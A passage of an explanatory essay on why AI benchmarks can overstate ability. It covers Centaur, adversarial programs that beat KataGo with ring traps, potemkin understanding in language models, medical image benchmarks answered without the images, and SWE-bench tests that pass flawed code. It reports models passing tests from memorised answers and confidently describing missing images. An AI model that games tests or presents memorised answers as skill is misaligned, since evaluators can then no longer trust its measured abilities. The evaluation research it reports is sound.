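| Standard psychological model of the task | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.1, before the training that produced Centaur | 0.63 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, with the outcomes removed from its notes | 0.67 |

Centaur's score means that it typically gave about a 60% chance to the option the person chose. Llama 4 Maverick came close, and Da Pelo and colleagues conclude that Centaur's success is not unique. But the notes they supplied listed where each rocket would go and which aliens would hand over treasure in each round, information the human players did not have. Without the outcomes, Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-5.1 did barely better than guessing. Da Pelo and colleagues also acknowledge that the two sets of scores come from different ways of estimating probabilities.

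The experiment therefore doesn't show that an ordinary language model can predict people as well as Centaur from the same information, but it does support their more general argument, perhaps by accident. A system that could look up the answers came within 0.03 of Centaur's score, and nobody would say it was making decisions as the human players did. So a good score on this measure can't be enough to show that a system decides as people do.

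They also rated Centaur's design against four requirements drawn from research on how people learn the task. Centaur met one, keeping information available between the first choice and the reward. It failed the other three: learning from each reward by updating itself, having a memory as limited as a person's, and planning using the chances of reaching each planet. Together with high marks for matching behaviour, this gave it a score of 0.42 out of 1 for cognitive plausibility.

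Centaur's score of zero for planning is hard to justify. Da Pelo and colleagues gave it that score because it produces its answer in a single pass, with no explicit record of where the rockets tend to go, but they did not use probes to look for one. Nobody gave Othello-GPT an explicit board either, but it developed one, which researchers found only by searching its internal activity and then confirmed by changing that activity. Running the same two experiments on Centaur would give better evidence of whether it plans than inspecting its design.

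Centaur's developers offered two kinds of evidence beyond choices. One came from response times. People generally take longer over uncertain choices, and the model's uncertainty about a choice accounted for 87% of the variation in how long people took to make it, compared with 75% for the original Llama. Da Pelo and colleagues seem right to reply that any model that predicts the choices well will also show which ones are uncertain, so the result adds little to the evidence from the choices.

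The other evidence came from brain scans. Centaur's internal activity predicted brain activity in people doing the two-step task better than the original Llama's did. In response, Da Pelo and colleagues asked language models to write down activity levels for 14 brain regions at each decision, and the best model's answers had an average correlation of 0.93 with the real scans. But they had shown the models an example of a typical scan, and a system that copied it every time could score well because their measure compares regions with one another at a single moment. Copying would not help on the Centaur test, which measures changes within each region over time. Their result therefore shows a weakness in one kind of correlation but does little to undermine the original finding.

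Centaur's record is strong evidence that it can predict choices in experiments like those it was trained on, so it could help a psychologist try out a design before recruiting volunteers. The record is much weaker evidence about how people make those choices. The standard psychological model predicts less accurately, but it includes a hypothesis about what happens between seeing the reward and making the next choice, which an experiment can show to be wrong.

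### Two ways to draw a skull

Two systems can produce identical output but work very differently inside. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, a 2025 paper, Akarsh Kumar and colleagues compared pairs of small neural networks that draw the same picture, such as a skull. Each network receives the coordinates of a point and calculates how that point should look. One network in each pair came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they found interesting. Kumar and colleagues trained the other in the usual way, by repeatedly reducing the difference between its output and the Picbreeder picture.

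Every unit inside such a network also has a value at each point, so the researchers could display each unit's contribution as a separate picture. The units in the Picbreeder network built up the skull from recognisable parts, while those in the trained network produced a jumble of fragments that added up to the same image.

Changing the strength of a single connection in the Picbreeder network opened and closed the skull's mouth, and changing another made it wink. In the trained network, similar changes distorted the picture in ways unrelated to the parts of a face. Kumar and colleagues suspect that large AI models contain the same kind of disorder and that it makes them worse at generalising and learning new things. Their direct comparison covers only these small networks, but it shows that conventional training can reproduce an output exactly without organising the network so that sensible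 variations are easy to make.

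## Go programs that beat champions and lose to a simple strategy

Othello-GPT only had to predict legal moves, which a program can do without playing well. Programs for the board game Go have to win, and their opponents choose many of the positions they face. A far weaker player can repeatedly beat the best of these programs with one kind of trap, even though the programs have beaten world champions and so had mastered the game by any ordinary test of play.

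In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and the opponent captures the group by filling the last of them. A group is alive if the opponent can't capture it however well they play, usually because it encloses two separate spaces that the opponent can't fill at the same time.

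In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one. KataGo, a free program that David Wu published in 2019, later became far stronger than any person by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates each side's chance of winning, and a search program uses these to explore how the game might continue. Training then adjusts the network so that its suggestions come closer to the moves the search selected, and its estimates closer to the actual results. This improves the next search, and the process repeats over millions of games.

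### A poor player that beats KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. It started with a random network, played against fixed copies of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It faced early versions of KataGo first, then stronger ones that searched more. Training it took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

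An earlier attempt had worked by getting KataGo to pass too soon when KataGo played without search. Wang and colleagues blocked this with a rule about passing and trained a new opponent. Without the rule, that opponent still won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo when KataGo examined about 4,000 positions per move, enough to make it much stronger than the best human players. When KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a powerful home computer, the opponent won 36 games out of 50.

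The new opponent was bad at Go. A novice on the research team beat it, and it ranked as a novice after more than 2,300 games against the public on an online server. It could not have beaten KataGo by playing better Go, so it must have been exploiting a specific weakness.

### The ring

An expert on the team, Kellin Pelrine, analysed a typical game. The opponent's first moves were so poor that KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90% before move 10. At move 20 the opponent began a small square group that looked dead. KataGo surrounded it with stones that joined into a ring. From move 74 the opponent surrounded the ring from outside, which took more than 100 moves.

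Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with simple moves and would then have won by a huge margin. Pelrine thought that even a player with only a few months' experience might have found them. KataGo played elsewhere, and the opponent captured the whole ring. In games like this, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture, sometimes until the move before.

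Wu's suggested explanation is that information about a group passes through the network from one stone to the next, and in a ring it can come back to where it started. If the network doesn't track which liberties it has counted, it may count the same one several times and rate the ring as much safer than it is. Rings are rare in normal play, so this mistake would seldom have made KataGo lose a game in training.

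To check that the ring itself was the problem, Wang and colleagues compared pairs of positions that differed by one or two stones, with the ring intact in one and broken in the other. The difference did not affect which groups were alive or the best move, but it greatly changed KataGo's estimate of who was winning.

More search helps KataGo up to a point. In ten board positions where it had chosen a losing move after examining 1,600 future positions, it found a winning move in eight when it examined 500,000. But opponents trained against KataGo when it searches more set traps that take longer to complete. In five board positions from games it had lost while examining a million future positions per move, KataGo still chose a losing move after examining a billion.

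Pelrine, whom Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot* describes as a strong amateur, also learned the strategy himself by studying the program's games. Without a computer's help, he won 14 of 15 games against a version of KataGo that was then the strongest program on the server. He even won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, enough for a professional to beat practically anyone. Other people have since beaten several other top programs the same way. The strategy is therefore one that people can understand and use, and it works on more than one network.

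### Three attempts at a repair

Wu began to repair KataGo in December 2022 by starting a small share of its practice games, at first 0.08%, from ring positions. The original opponent soon lost nearly every game. Wang and colleagues then trained that opponent further, and it won 47% of games against the repaired KataGo.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) continued this contest. One new opponent used a ring to win 65% of games against the KataGo of December 2023. Another used a different method, in which KataGo gave away two stones for no good reason, and won 91% of games against a more limited search. Wu added positions from both to KataGo's training, which cut their win rates to 3% and 0%. Tseng and colleagues then trained another opponent, which built a larger ring and won 75% of games against the KataGo of May 2024.

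The second repair was nine rounds of adversarial training. In each round, KataGo trained partly against the latest opponent until it stopped improving, and the opponent then trained against the new KataGo. The final version reliably beat every opponent it had trained against, but lost to one trained after the last round.

The third repair replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from neighbouring points and builds up a view of the whole board layer by layer. Some people suspected that this design caused the trouble with rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a new program with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. It won two of three games against professionals but had the same weakness.

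| Repair | Positions examined per move | Wins by a newly trained opponent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,096 | 97% |
| Practice on ring positions (May 2024) | 4,096 | 75% |
| Practice on ring positions (May 2024) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of adversarial training | 4,096 | 59% |
| Nine rounds of adversarial training | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The first two repairs made KataGo harder to beat, but the new opponents needed only 9% and 26% of the computing that had gone into the versions they beat. The result against the transformer is less impressive by this measure, because the opponent had used over four times as much computing as the transformer. But the original opponent, trained only against KataGo, won 2.5% of its games against the transformer when the transformer searched less, even though novices can beat that opponent.

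These results may not apply to today's KataGo. The newest version that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, and KataGo's news page lists new releases and networks from 2025. Tseng and colleagues also mention a network that combines convolutions with a transformer. It handles a set of ring positions better than a convolutional network of similar size, but still gets some wrong. Researchers have reduced the weakness, but they have not shown that any top program is free of it.

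### Average and worst-case skill

KataGo's results look contradictory only if we expect a single number to describe its skill. Its average-case skill is how often it wins against the opponents it usually meets:

average win rate = sum over opponents of P(meeting the opponent) × P(beating that opponent)

A Go program's worst-case skill is its win rate against the opponent best at beating it. If a ring trap came up by chance in one ordinary game in 10,000, and KataGo lost every such game, its average win rate would fall by no more than 0.01 percentage points, too little for any tournament to detect. But an opponent who can set the trap on purpose beats KataGo in most games.

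A match in July 2026 tested the average kind of skill. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, started with two extra stones and beat KataGo two games to one, as the Chinese news site 观察者网 reported in *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). In the deciding game, KataGo had only 20 seconds per move, and Shin won by avoiding fights and securing territory. Few people had expected a human to win even with the extra stones. The world's best player therefore needed a head start to beat KataGo with good Go, while an amateur who knew about rings could beat a version of it even after giving it a nine-stone head start.

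Any player will lose to a strong enough opponent, so losing in the worst case doesn't always show that a skill is missing. Tseng and colleagues propose a fairer standard. A program falls short if, at some point in a game, a person of ordinary skill could take over without hindsight and reliably get a much better result. All the programs they tested fail this standard. In a ring trap, an amateur would capture the small group inside the ring, which has few liberties and no way to escape.

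### A missing concept or a blind spot

KataGo may never have learned the general concept of a living group, only a method that works for the shapes that come up in normal play. The paired positions support this, because KataGo's estimate changed when only the ring did. It therefore fails Harding and Sharadin's checks. The transformer made the same mistake on a small board. It gave white an 80% chance of winning in a position that black was winning. Changing one stone to break the ring cut this to 2%, with black still winning.

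The other interpretation is that KataGo has the skill but also a rare blind spot, as human experts do. It judges ordinary groups better than any person, even in new positions, so it can't be relying on memorised examples. Its mistakes about rings also depend on how much it searches. When the transformer examined 2,048 positions instead of 512, it gave white only a 6.5% chance of winning in the ring position, which suggests that it can sometimes correct itself.

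The comparison with human experts is also a little unfair to KataGo, because nobody can play thousands of games against a copy of a human champion that never learns from its defeats. If someone could, they might find traps that work on the champion too. But a person who has fallen for a ring trap can learn the general lesson, and Tseng and colleagues say that someone who could beat one version of the trap could almost certainly beat them all. KataGo practised on a large number of rings and still lost to rings of a different size or with a different group inside.

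Training KataGo on some kinds of ring and testing it on others could help decide between the interpretations. If it had only a blind spot, training on a few kinds should correct its judgement of the rest, but if it lacked the concept, it would have to learn each kind separately. The existing evidence is mixed. The first four rounds of adversarial training each improved KataGo's results against a ring-building opponent it had never practised against, but later rounds did not.

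Researchers could also look inside the network, as they did with Othello-GPT. Wang and colleagues found a few signals in one late layer that changed sharply when a ring was broken, and training on ring positions changed the same signals. If correcting those signals made KataGo judge every kind of ring correctly, that would point to a single fault in an otherwise general method, but if each kind needed its own correction, the method was probably never general.

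Paired positions can test for a concept in other systems too. In Go, a group is in *atari* when it has only one liberty left. *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026) gave a language model 1,000 pairs of positions in which the same move puts a group in atari in one position but not in the other. The model got both right in only 14.6% of pairs, and answered "atari" for both in 58.1%. It seemed to recognise groups that looked in trouble without checking how many liberties the move would leave. KataGo's skill is far more general, but the repairs did not carry over to new rings, which suggests that its method for judging groups is still narrower than an amateur's concept.

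### What an opponent in training can prove

In its ordinary training, KataGo plays against a copy of itself that is trying to win. The copy misjudges rings in the same way, so it is unlikely to build a trap around one. Tseng and colleagues think this may be why so many Go programs share the weakness. Like an image generator that has fooled its own discriminator, a program that has stopped losing to its training opponent may still have faults that the opponent can't exploit.

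Practising against more varied opponents helps, but it takes a lot of computing. Over the nine rounds, finding the traps took 18 times as much computing as learning to avoid them. Beating every opponent from training is therefore weak evidence of mastery. Training a new opponent against the finished program is a better test.

Even that test can mislead. Tseng and colleagues trained two more opponents against the version of KataGo that had been through all nine rounds. They won 81% and 91% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move, but only about 5% when it examined 4,096, and further training didn't help. Someone who had tried only those two might have concluded that KataGo was safe as long as it searched enough. But the opponent that won 59% of games at 4,096 positions had started from a different point and trained for longer.

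## Language models that pass examinations written for people

KataGo's trouble with rings is surprising because people who play Go that well don't have it. Examinations depend on similar patterns in human ability. An examiner can ask only a few questions, so the result is useful only if people who answer them correctly can usually do the rest of the subject too. This mostly works because people's mistakes are predictable. A student who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one question can reveal the error. A language model may make mistakes that no student makes, and examiners have had no reason to write questions that would reveal those mistakes.

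Models can have a very different mix of abilities from people. *An Exam for Active Observers* (July 2026) describes 85 visual puzzles of 17 kinds, such as counting the loops in a tangle. Three people averaged 96.1%. GPT-5.5, the best of six leading models, scored 10.6%, and Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5%, though it is very good at reasoning and programming. The models also tended to solve different puzzles from one another. A person who can write a complex program can almost certainly count loops, but we can't assume the same of a model.

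Even within a single subject, passing one test can fail to predict success on another. *Physics Knowledge in Frontier Models* (2025) tested whether models could predict events in physical scenes, and whether they had the simpler perception and knowledge that a person would need to do so. On one group of questions, models that passed all the simpler tests were barely more likely to predict correctly, and sometimes less likely. The researchers concluded that the models often relied on shortcuts.

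### Potemkin understanding

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, stated precisely when a short examination works. They define an interpretation of a concept as a function f that marks each relevant piece of text, such as a possible definition or example, as valid or invalid. One interpretation, f*, is correct. A keystone set S is a minimal set of items such that, for any interpretation f that a person might hold,

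if f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

Any person who gets every item in S right must therefore understand the concept. But a model's interpretation may be one no person would hold, so it can agree with f* on all of S and still be wrong elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the sham Potemkin villages. An examination based on keystones is guaranteed to test whether models understand a concept only if they misunderstand concepts in the same ways as people.

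To look for such cases, the researchers chose 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. They treated a correct definition as the keystone, and seven models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The models then had to judge whether examples fitted the concept, produce new examples, and edit examples so that they did or didn't fit. The table shows how often the models went wrong on concepts they had defined correctly.

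| Model | Judging | Producing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25% | 23% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 38% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27% | 41% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24% | 39% | 52% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29% | 38% | 36% |
| Llama 3.3 | 29% | 43% | 36% |
| Qwen2-VL | 33% | 62% | 52% |
| All seven | 28% | 40% | 40% |

Guessing would produce a 50% error rate on the judging task. The paper doubles the error rates for this task so that 1 represents guessing, and the table shows them without the doubling.

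In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, then filled a gap in a poem with a word that, when asked, it correctly said didn't rhyme. To measure how common such contradictions were, Mancoridis and colleagues had models produce examples of concepts and later judge them. GPT-4o's judgements contradicted its examples 32% of the time, so consistent misunderstandings of the concepts can't fully explain its errors. For DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which reason at length before answering, the rate was only about 2%.

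In a broader test, models wrote new questions related to ones they had answered correctly, answered them, and graded the answers. About 31% of the grades did not match the expected grade, and o3-mini did no better than average. Mancoridis and colleagues treat this rate as a lower limit on misunderstanding, because each mismatch means that either the answer or the grade is wrong. But a careless slip or an ambiguous question would also produce a mismatch.

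### How people would have done

The main weakness of the study is that nobody gave the tasks to people. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that students also memorise definitions they can't apply. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of errors that they think no one who understood the concept would make, but examples can't replace a human error rate. The post's own guess is that people would go wrong less than 20–30% of the time. (It halves all the error rates in the paper's main table, although only the judging figures had been doubled, so it makes the models look better than they were.)

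The post also criticises the examples of psychological biases, which came from 40 comments on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Experts labelled the comments, but it may be debatable whether a stranger's story shows a particular bias. The literary and game theory examples don't have this problem.

Asking for a definition is also a very short examination. Mancoridis and colleagues therefore tried requiring models to judge several examples correctly as well, but this made a pass only slightly better at predicting success on ten further questions. Their formal definition of understanding is too strict in another way, since a single mistake makes f differ from f*, and by that standard hardly any person understands anything. The experiment is good evidence that a correct definition from one of these models was a poor guide to whether it could use the concept, but it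 doesn't show that examinations written for people are useless for testing models.

The seven models are now old, and results from later ones are mixed. *Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) tested two small models on a market game in which sellers choose their locations. GPT-4.1-mini stated the right answer in about a quarter of 135 cases but acted on it in only one. GPT-5-mini acted correctly more often. Under one of five conditions, its stated answers and its actions were each right 25.9% of the time, but even then it sometimes stated the right answer and acted wrongly.

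The false-belief puzzles that psychologists wrote for people provide more encouraging evidence. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) reports that reasoning models coped with most alterations to the puzzles and got only two completely wrong. The researchers think those two require picturing the scene. A model that had only memorised the original puzzles should have failed on many more.

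### Medical knowledge and medical advice

Language models score almost perfectly on medical licensing examinations, which test people who will also have years of practice with patients. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the models' medical knowledge helps people who consult them at home. The study appeared as a preprint in April 2025 and in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. Andrew Bean, its first author, also led the review of 445 benchmarks.

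Between August and October 2024, 1,298 people in the UK each received one or two of ten scenarios, such as a student who suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. They chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered. Three groups consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used their usual methods, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

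When given the full scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were about 1.8 times those of the people using the models.

Some of the loss came from what users told the models. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66–73% of conversations, much less often than when they were given the full scenario. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that 16 began with incomplete information, and in nine of those the user never mentioned any further symptoms. The models were also inconsistent. Two users described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, and a model advised one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

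Users also chose poorly among the models' suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. The users' final lists were 39% correct, only slightly better than the suggestions as a whole. In about half or more of the conversations where a relevant condition came up, the user left it out of the answer.

The failure to identify conditions seems to come from lacking a different skill rather than medical knowledge. A licensing examination gives the important facts in writing, while a doctor has to find out what the patient hasn't thought to mention and make clear which possibility matters most. The participants contributed to the failure, but patients will too, so a medical assistant has to cope with that.

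The models were fairly weak at choosing a course of action, however, even without a user. Given the full scenario, they were right only 56.3% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. Their examination results did not reveal this weakness. People using the models were right less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group.

Two follow-up tests also failed to predict how well people would do. Bean and colleagues collected 236 examination questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80% on them while its users scored below 20%. They also had language models play the patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but they did poorly on different scenarios from real people. A simulated patient may describe symptoms more completely than a worried person would, which would remove the difficulty the test is meant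 to measure.

That is a reason for caution about *MentalHospital* (July 2026), which compared 12 models with clinicians and trainees in a simulated psychiatric hospital. It reported that trainees scored on average 27 points higher on objective measures than Baichuan-M2, the strongest specialised medical model. Experts were rated above the best models for interviewing (4.25 against 3.72), but below them for diagnostic rigour (2.54 against 3.14) and expressed empathy (1.22 against 2.16). These results support the idea that interviewing is a separate skill, which a model can lack while reasoning well about a diagnosis.

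Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but don't know whether people using those models will do better. The study's participants were healthy people acting out a written scenario, and someone who is really ill might describe the symptoms either more carefully or less carefully.

### Reading an X-ray without the X-ray

A simple follow-up test for medical benchmarks with images is to remove the images. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, September 2025) did this with multiple-choice questions from the medical journals JAMA and the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM). The table shows GPT-5's scores.

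| Questions | With image | Without image |
|---|---|---|
| JAMA | 86.6% | 82.9% |
| NEJM | 80.9% | 67.6% |
| 175 NEJM questions that need the image | 66.3% | 37.7% |

Clinicians judged that most JAMA questions could be answered from the text, so a high score there may reflect sound medical reasoning but is poor evidence that a model can read images. The 175 questions are more revealing because clinicians had agreed that they required the image, and guessing would give 20%.

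To find out how GPT-5 beat chance, Gu and colleagues replaced the wrong options with unrelated ones from other questions. Its score rose to 90.9% with the image, since unrelated options are easy to rule out, but fell to 20% without the image. It had apparently been relying on the familiar set of options, or on memorised questions that are available online.

Gu and colleagues then took 40 questions and swapped each image for one that made a different option correct. GPT-5's score fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. They interpret the drop as a reliance on learned links between images and answers, but acknowledge that the new images may have been harder to read. A model that ignored the images would have kept choosing the old answers and scored far below 51.7%, so GPT-5 could use images, though less well than its benchmark score suggested.

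*MIRAGE* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, March 2026) found the same problem in newer models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Across six image and video benchmarks, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average without any visual input. This ratio isn't adjusted for lucky guesses. On a four-option test, a model that normally scored 50% would keep half its score by guessing. When images were missing in a separate test, the models still confidently described them more than 60% of the time.

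Asadi and colleagues also trained a small language model, with 3 billion parameters and no ability to process images, on the questions and answers from a large chest X-ray benchmark. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat all the leading models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. Its training on that benchmark gave it an advantage. The false pass rate is usually hard to measure because we can't be certain that a system lacks the skill, but we can be certain that a model without images can't read X-rays. If such a model can outscore radiologists, a high score on this benchmark is almost no evidence that a system can read X-rays.

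To find questions that can be answered without the image, benchmark designers often withhold it and tell a model to guess. Asadi and colleagues found that GPT-5.1, given no image, scored markedly lower when told to guess than when it answered as if the image were there. The guessing test would therefore miss many questions that a model can answer from the text.

### What 445 benchmarks had in common

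These medical benchmarks are not unusual. The November 2025 review by Bean and colleagues found that 38.2% of language model benchmarks used human examinations or other existing sources, while fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Only 32.4% compared the results with a human baseline, which the potemkin study lacked, and only 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty.

The reviewers started with 46,114 conference articles, narrowed them down by keyword and with a language model, and then read the remaining articles themselves. For most articles a single expert answered the questions, and when two experts read the same article they agreed only moderately. The review covers conference papers up to 2024, so it leaves out newer benchmarks and many that companies have developed. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but nearly every article had at least one weakness.

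Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations:

- Define the ability being tested, and measure its parts separately.
- Remove or control for other abilities that affect the score.
- Choose questions that represent the whole range of the task.
- Explain the limits of any reused material.
- Check for contamination, and keep some questions private.
- Report uncertainty and use statistics to compare models.
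- Analyse the errors to see whether they reflect the ability being tested.
- Justify the claim that the test measures that ability.

They apply this list to GSM8K, the set of school arithmetic problems that Fanconi and colleagues used for training. They consider it a generally valid test of school mathematics, partly because its developers wrote original problems and checked them with people. But models do significantly worse on new problems of the same kind, probably because of contamination. They also recommend caution in treating the score as a measure of general logical reasoning.

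The advice on choosing questions and analysing errors is the most relevant to the potemkin problem. Human examinations rarely ask the same question in several wordings, because people seldom need to be tested that way. Models are sensitive to small changes in wording, so their examinations should include reworded questions. No list of questions can anticipate every mistake that only a machine would make, but examiners can use the errors found in one model to write questions for the next.

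### Formats that hide a skill

A test can also make a model look worse than it is. In the review, 21.1% of benchmarks required answers in a structured format, such as JSON, which can be difficult in itself. Bean and colleagues recommend testing the format separately and allowing another attempt when only the format is wrong. The developers of GSM8K similarly gave their model a calculator so that arithmetic slips wouldn't hide good reasoning.

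Scoring rules can penalise sensible behaviour. On the 175 questions that needed an image, GPT-4o scored only 3.4% without one, far below chance, because it often declined to answer. A ranking by text-only scores would put it last, although declining was the right response. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (October 2026) describes training that encourages this response. Across ten base models, the training cut the rate of answers based on missing or wrong images from 45–88% to 3–18%, but the models also declined some questions with valid images. A benchmark that counts only correct answers would lower their scores for declining valid questions without crediting them for declining the others.

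Instructions that help one model may hurt another. When Gu and colleagues asked models to reason step by step about medical images, accuracy fell for every model except o4-mini, which gained 2 to 5 points. In the false-belief study, a model corrected a wrong answer when the researchers asked for its reasoning. The model may already have been able to solve the puzzle, though a follow-up question can also hint that the answer was wrong.

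Repeated attempts can reveal an ability that a single attempt misses. Bean and colleagues mention a study by Phuong and colleagues in which the best results came from responses that the model was unlikely to give, so it could do the tasks but usually didn't. Repeated attempts can also succeed by luck. Ten random guesses at a question with four options will include the right answer 94% of the time. Success after many attempts is therefore better evidence of a hidden skill when a model is very unlikely to produce the answer by chance, such as the result of a long calculation.

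## Computer programs that pass their tests and proofs that pass a checker

A confident tone can help a wrong answer get past a human rater, and a familiar layout can help it get past a machine discriminator. Neither affects the result when a computer runs a program on test inputs or checks a formal proof step by step. But people still have to decide what the computer checks, and work that passes may not be what they wanted.

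### A wrong program that passes

Programmers usually check their work with unit tests, short pieces of code that run one part of a program on a chosen input and compare the result with the expected one. Suppose a programmer wants a function that finds the median of a list, which is the middle number when the list is in order of size, and writes this in the language Python:

```
def median(numbers):
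    return numbers[len(numbers) // 2]
```

Suppose a function meant to find the median of a list returns whatever is in the middle position. One unit test checks that the median of [1, 5, 9] is 5, and another that the median of [2, 3, 8, 10, 11] is 8. The function passes both because the programmer happened to choose lists that were already in order. But it never sorts the list, so given [9, 1, 5] it returns 1 instead of 5.

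The false pass rate of a set of unit tests depends on which inputs their author thought of. More tests lower it, but nobody can try every input, since even a function that adds two 64-bit whole numbers has about 3 × 10³⁸ of them. Unit tests also can't show whether another programmer could understand the code or safely change it.

### The same changes, tested and read

METR, in *Research Update* (2025), compared automatic tests with human review of the same AI-written code. An agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two open-source projects. Each task had taken the projects' own programmers between 20 minutes and four hours. METR tested the agent's code with unit tests that those programmers had written and the agent had not seen.

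The agent passed all the tests in 38% of its attempts. METR's researchers then read 15 of its changes, each for a different task, and judged that none could be merged into the project's main code without much more work. The table shows how often they found each kind of fault.

| Fault | 11 changes that failed the tests | 4 changes that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
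| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or wrong | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or data-type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other poor code | 64% | 50% |

The tests were a fairly good guide to whether the main function worked, which is what they were written to check. Other faults were about as common in changes that passed as in those that failed, so the tests gave almost no indication of them. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to finish a change that had passed, about a third of the time the original programmers took to complete a whole task.

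Four passing changes are too few for precise conclusions, and both projects have stricter standards than most software projects. METR excluded several other attempts in which the agent found the human solution online, since copied code would pass the tests whether or not the agent could have written it.

METR (2026) followed this with a larger study based on SWE-bench Verified, which was then a standard benchmark for AI programmers. The benchmark contains 500 problems that users reported in 12 Python projects, each with the unit tests from the change that originally fixed it. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. Others already pass and should still pass afterwards if the change hasn't broken anything they cover. The model receives the report and the old code but not the tests.

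METR asked four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, to review 296 changes by five AI models. 265 of these changes had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human changes, and didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change. Their projects had merged all of the human changes years earlier, but the maintainers approved only 68% of them.

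That 68% is the pass rate for work known to be acceptable, so one maintainer's rejection is fairly weak evidence that a change is bad. METR adjusted for this by measuring the models against 68% instead of 100%. Even so, it concluded that maintainers would not have merged about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Some rejected changes were only untidy or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere or didn't fix the reported problem, so incorrect programs had passed the tests as well as badly written ones.

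The models, the newest of which dates from 2025, had only one attempt, while a human programmer can usually respond to a maintainer's comments and try again. METR thinks better instructions could correct many of the faults, and it doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable changes. But METR also told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favoured the models.

### Tests that rejected correct programs

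In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, which it had helped to create. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 often failed. Experienced engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, mostly tests that required details the problem description didn't mention. In one case the tests checked for a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct fix that used any other name would fail.

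The flawed problems make up 16% of the benchmark, and there may be more among those that OpenAI didn't audit. The research organisation Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark itself, had earlier estimated an error rate of 5–10%. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now carries the label "Flawed". Even without these errors, the benchmark is narrow. Epoch AI found that it mainly tests simple repairs in a few well-known projects.

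Tests that reject correct programs can understate a model's skill, but a model can also pass them from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required an option called `edit_only`, which the description didn't require. The model wrote in its reasoning that the software had gained an option of that name around version 4.1. A skilled programmer who had never seen the original repair would have had to guess the name, so this pass is better evidence of memory than of skill.

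OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about the benchmark to see what they remembered. GPT-5.2 reproduced one of the original repairs, and Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from another repair verbatim. Gemini 3 Flash gave details of a problem and its solution when given only the problem's ID.

OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew that advice after a second audit. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. Some tests were again too strict, while others checked so little that an incomplete repair could pass. Human reviewers thought this second problem was the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks. Strict tests can therefore make a benchmark's score too low and lenient ones can make it too high, and these errors need not cancel out.

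### Would a maintainer merge it?

FrontierCode, a benchmark from the AI company Cognition, tries to measure directly whether a project would accept a model's work. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 20 maintainers each spent over 40 hours on every task they built, writing down what they would require of a change to their own project. Unit tests check whether the program works, and a language model adapts the tests if a correct solution uses different names. Other rules limit which files a change may touch. A second language model judges qualities such as readability.

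The model being tested must usually also write unit tests that fail on the original, faulty code, because a test that passes while the bug is still there hasn't detected it.

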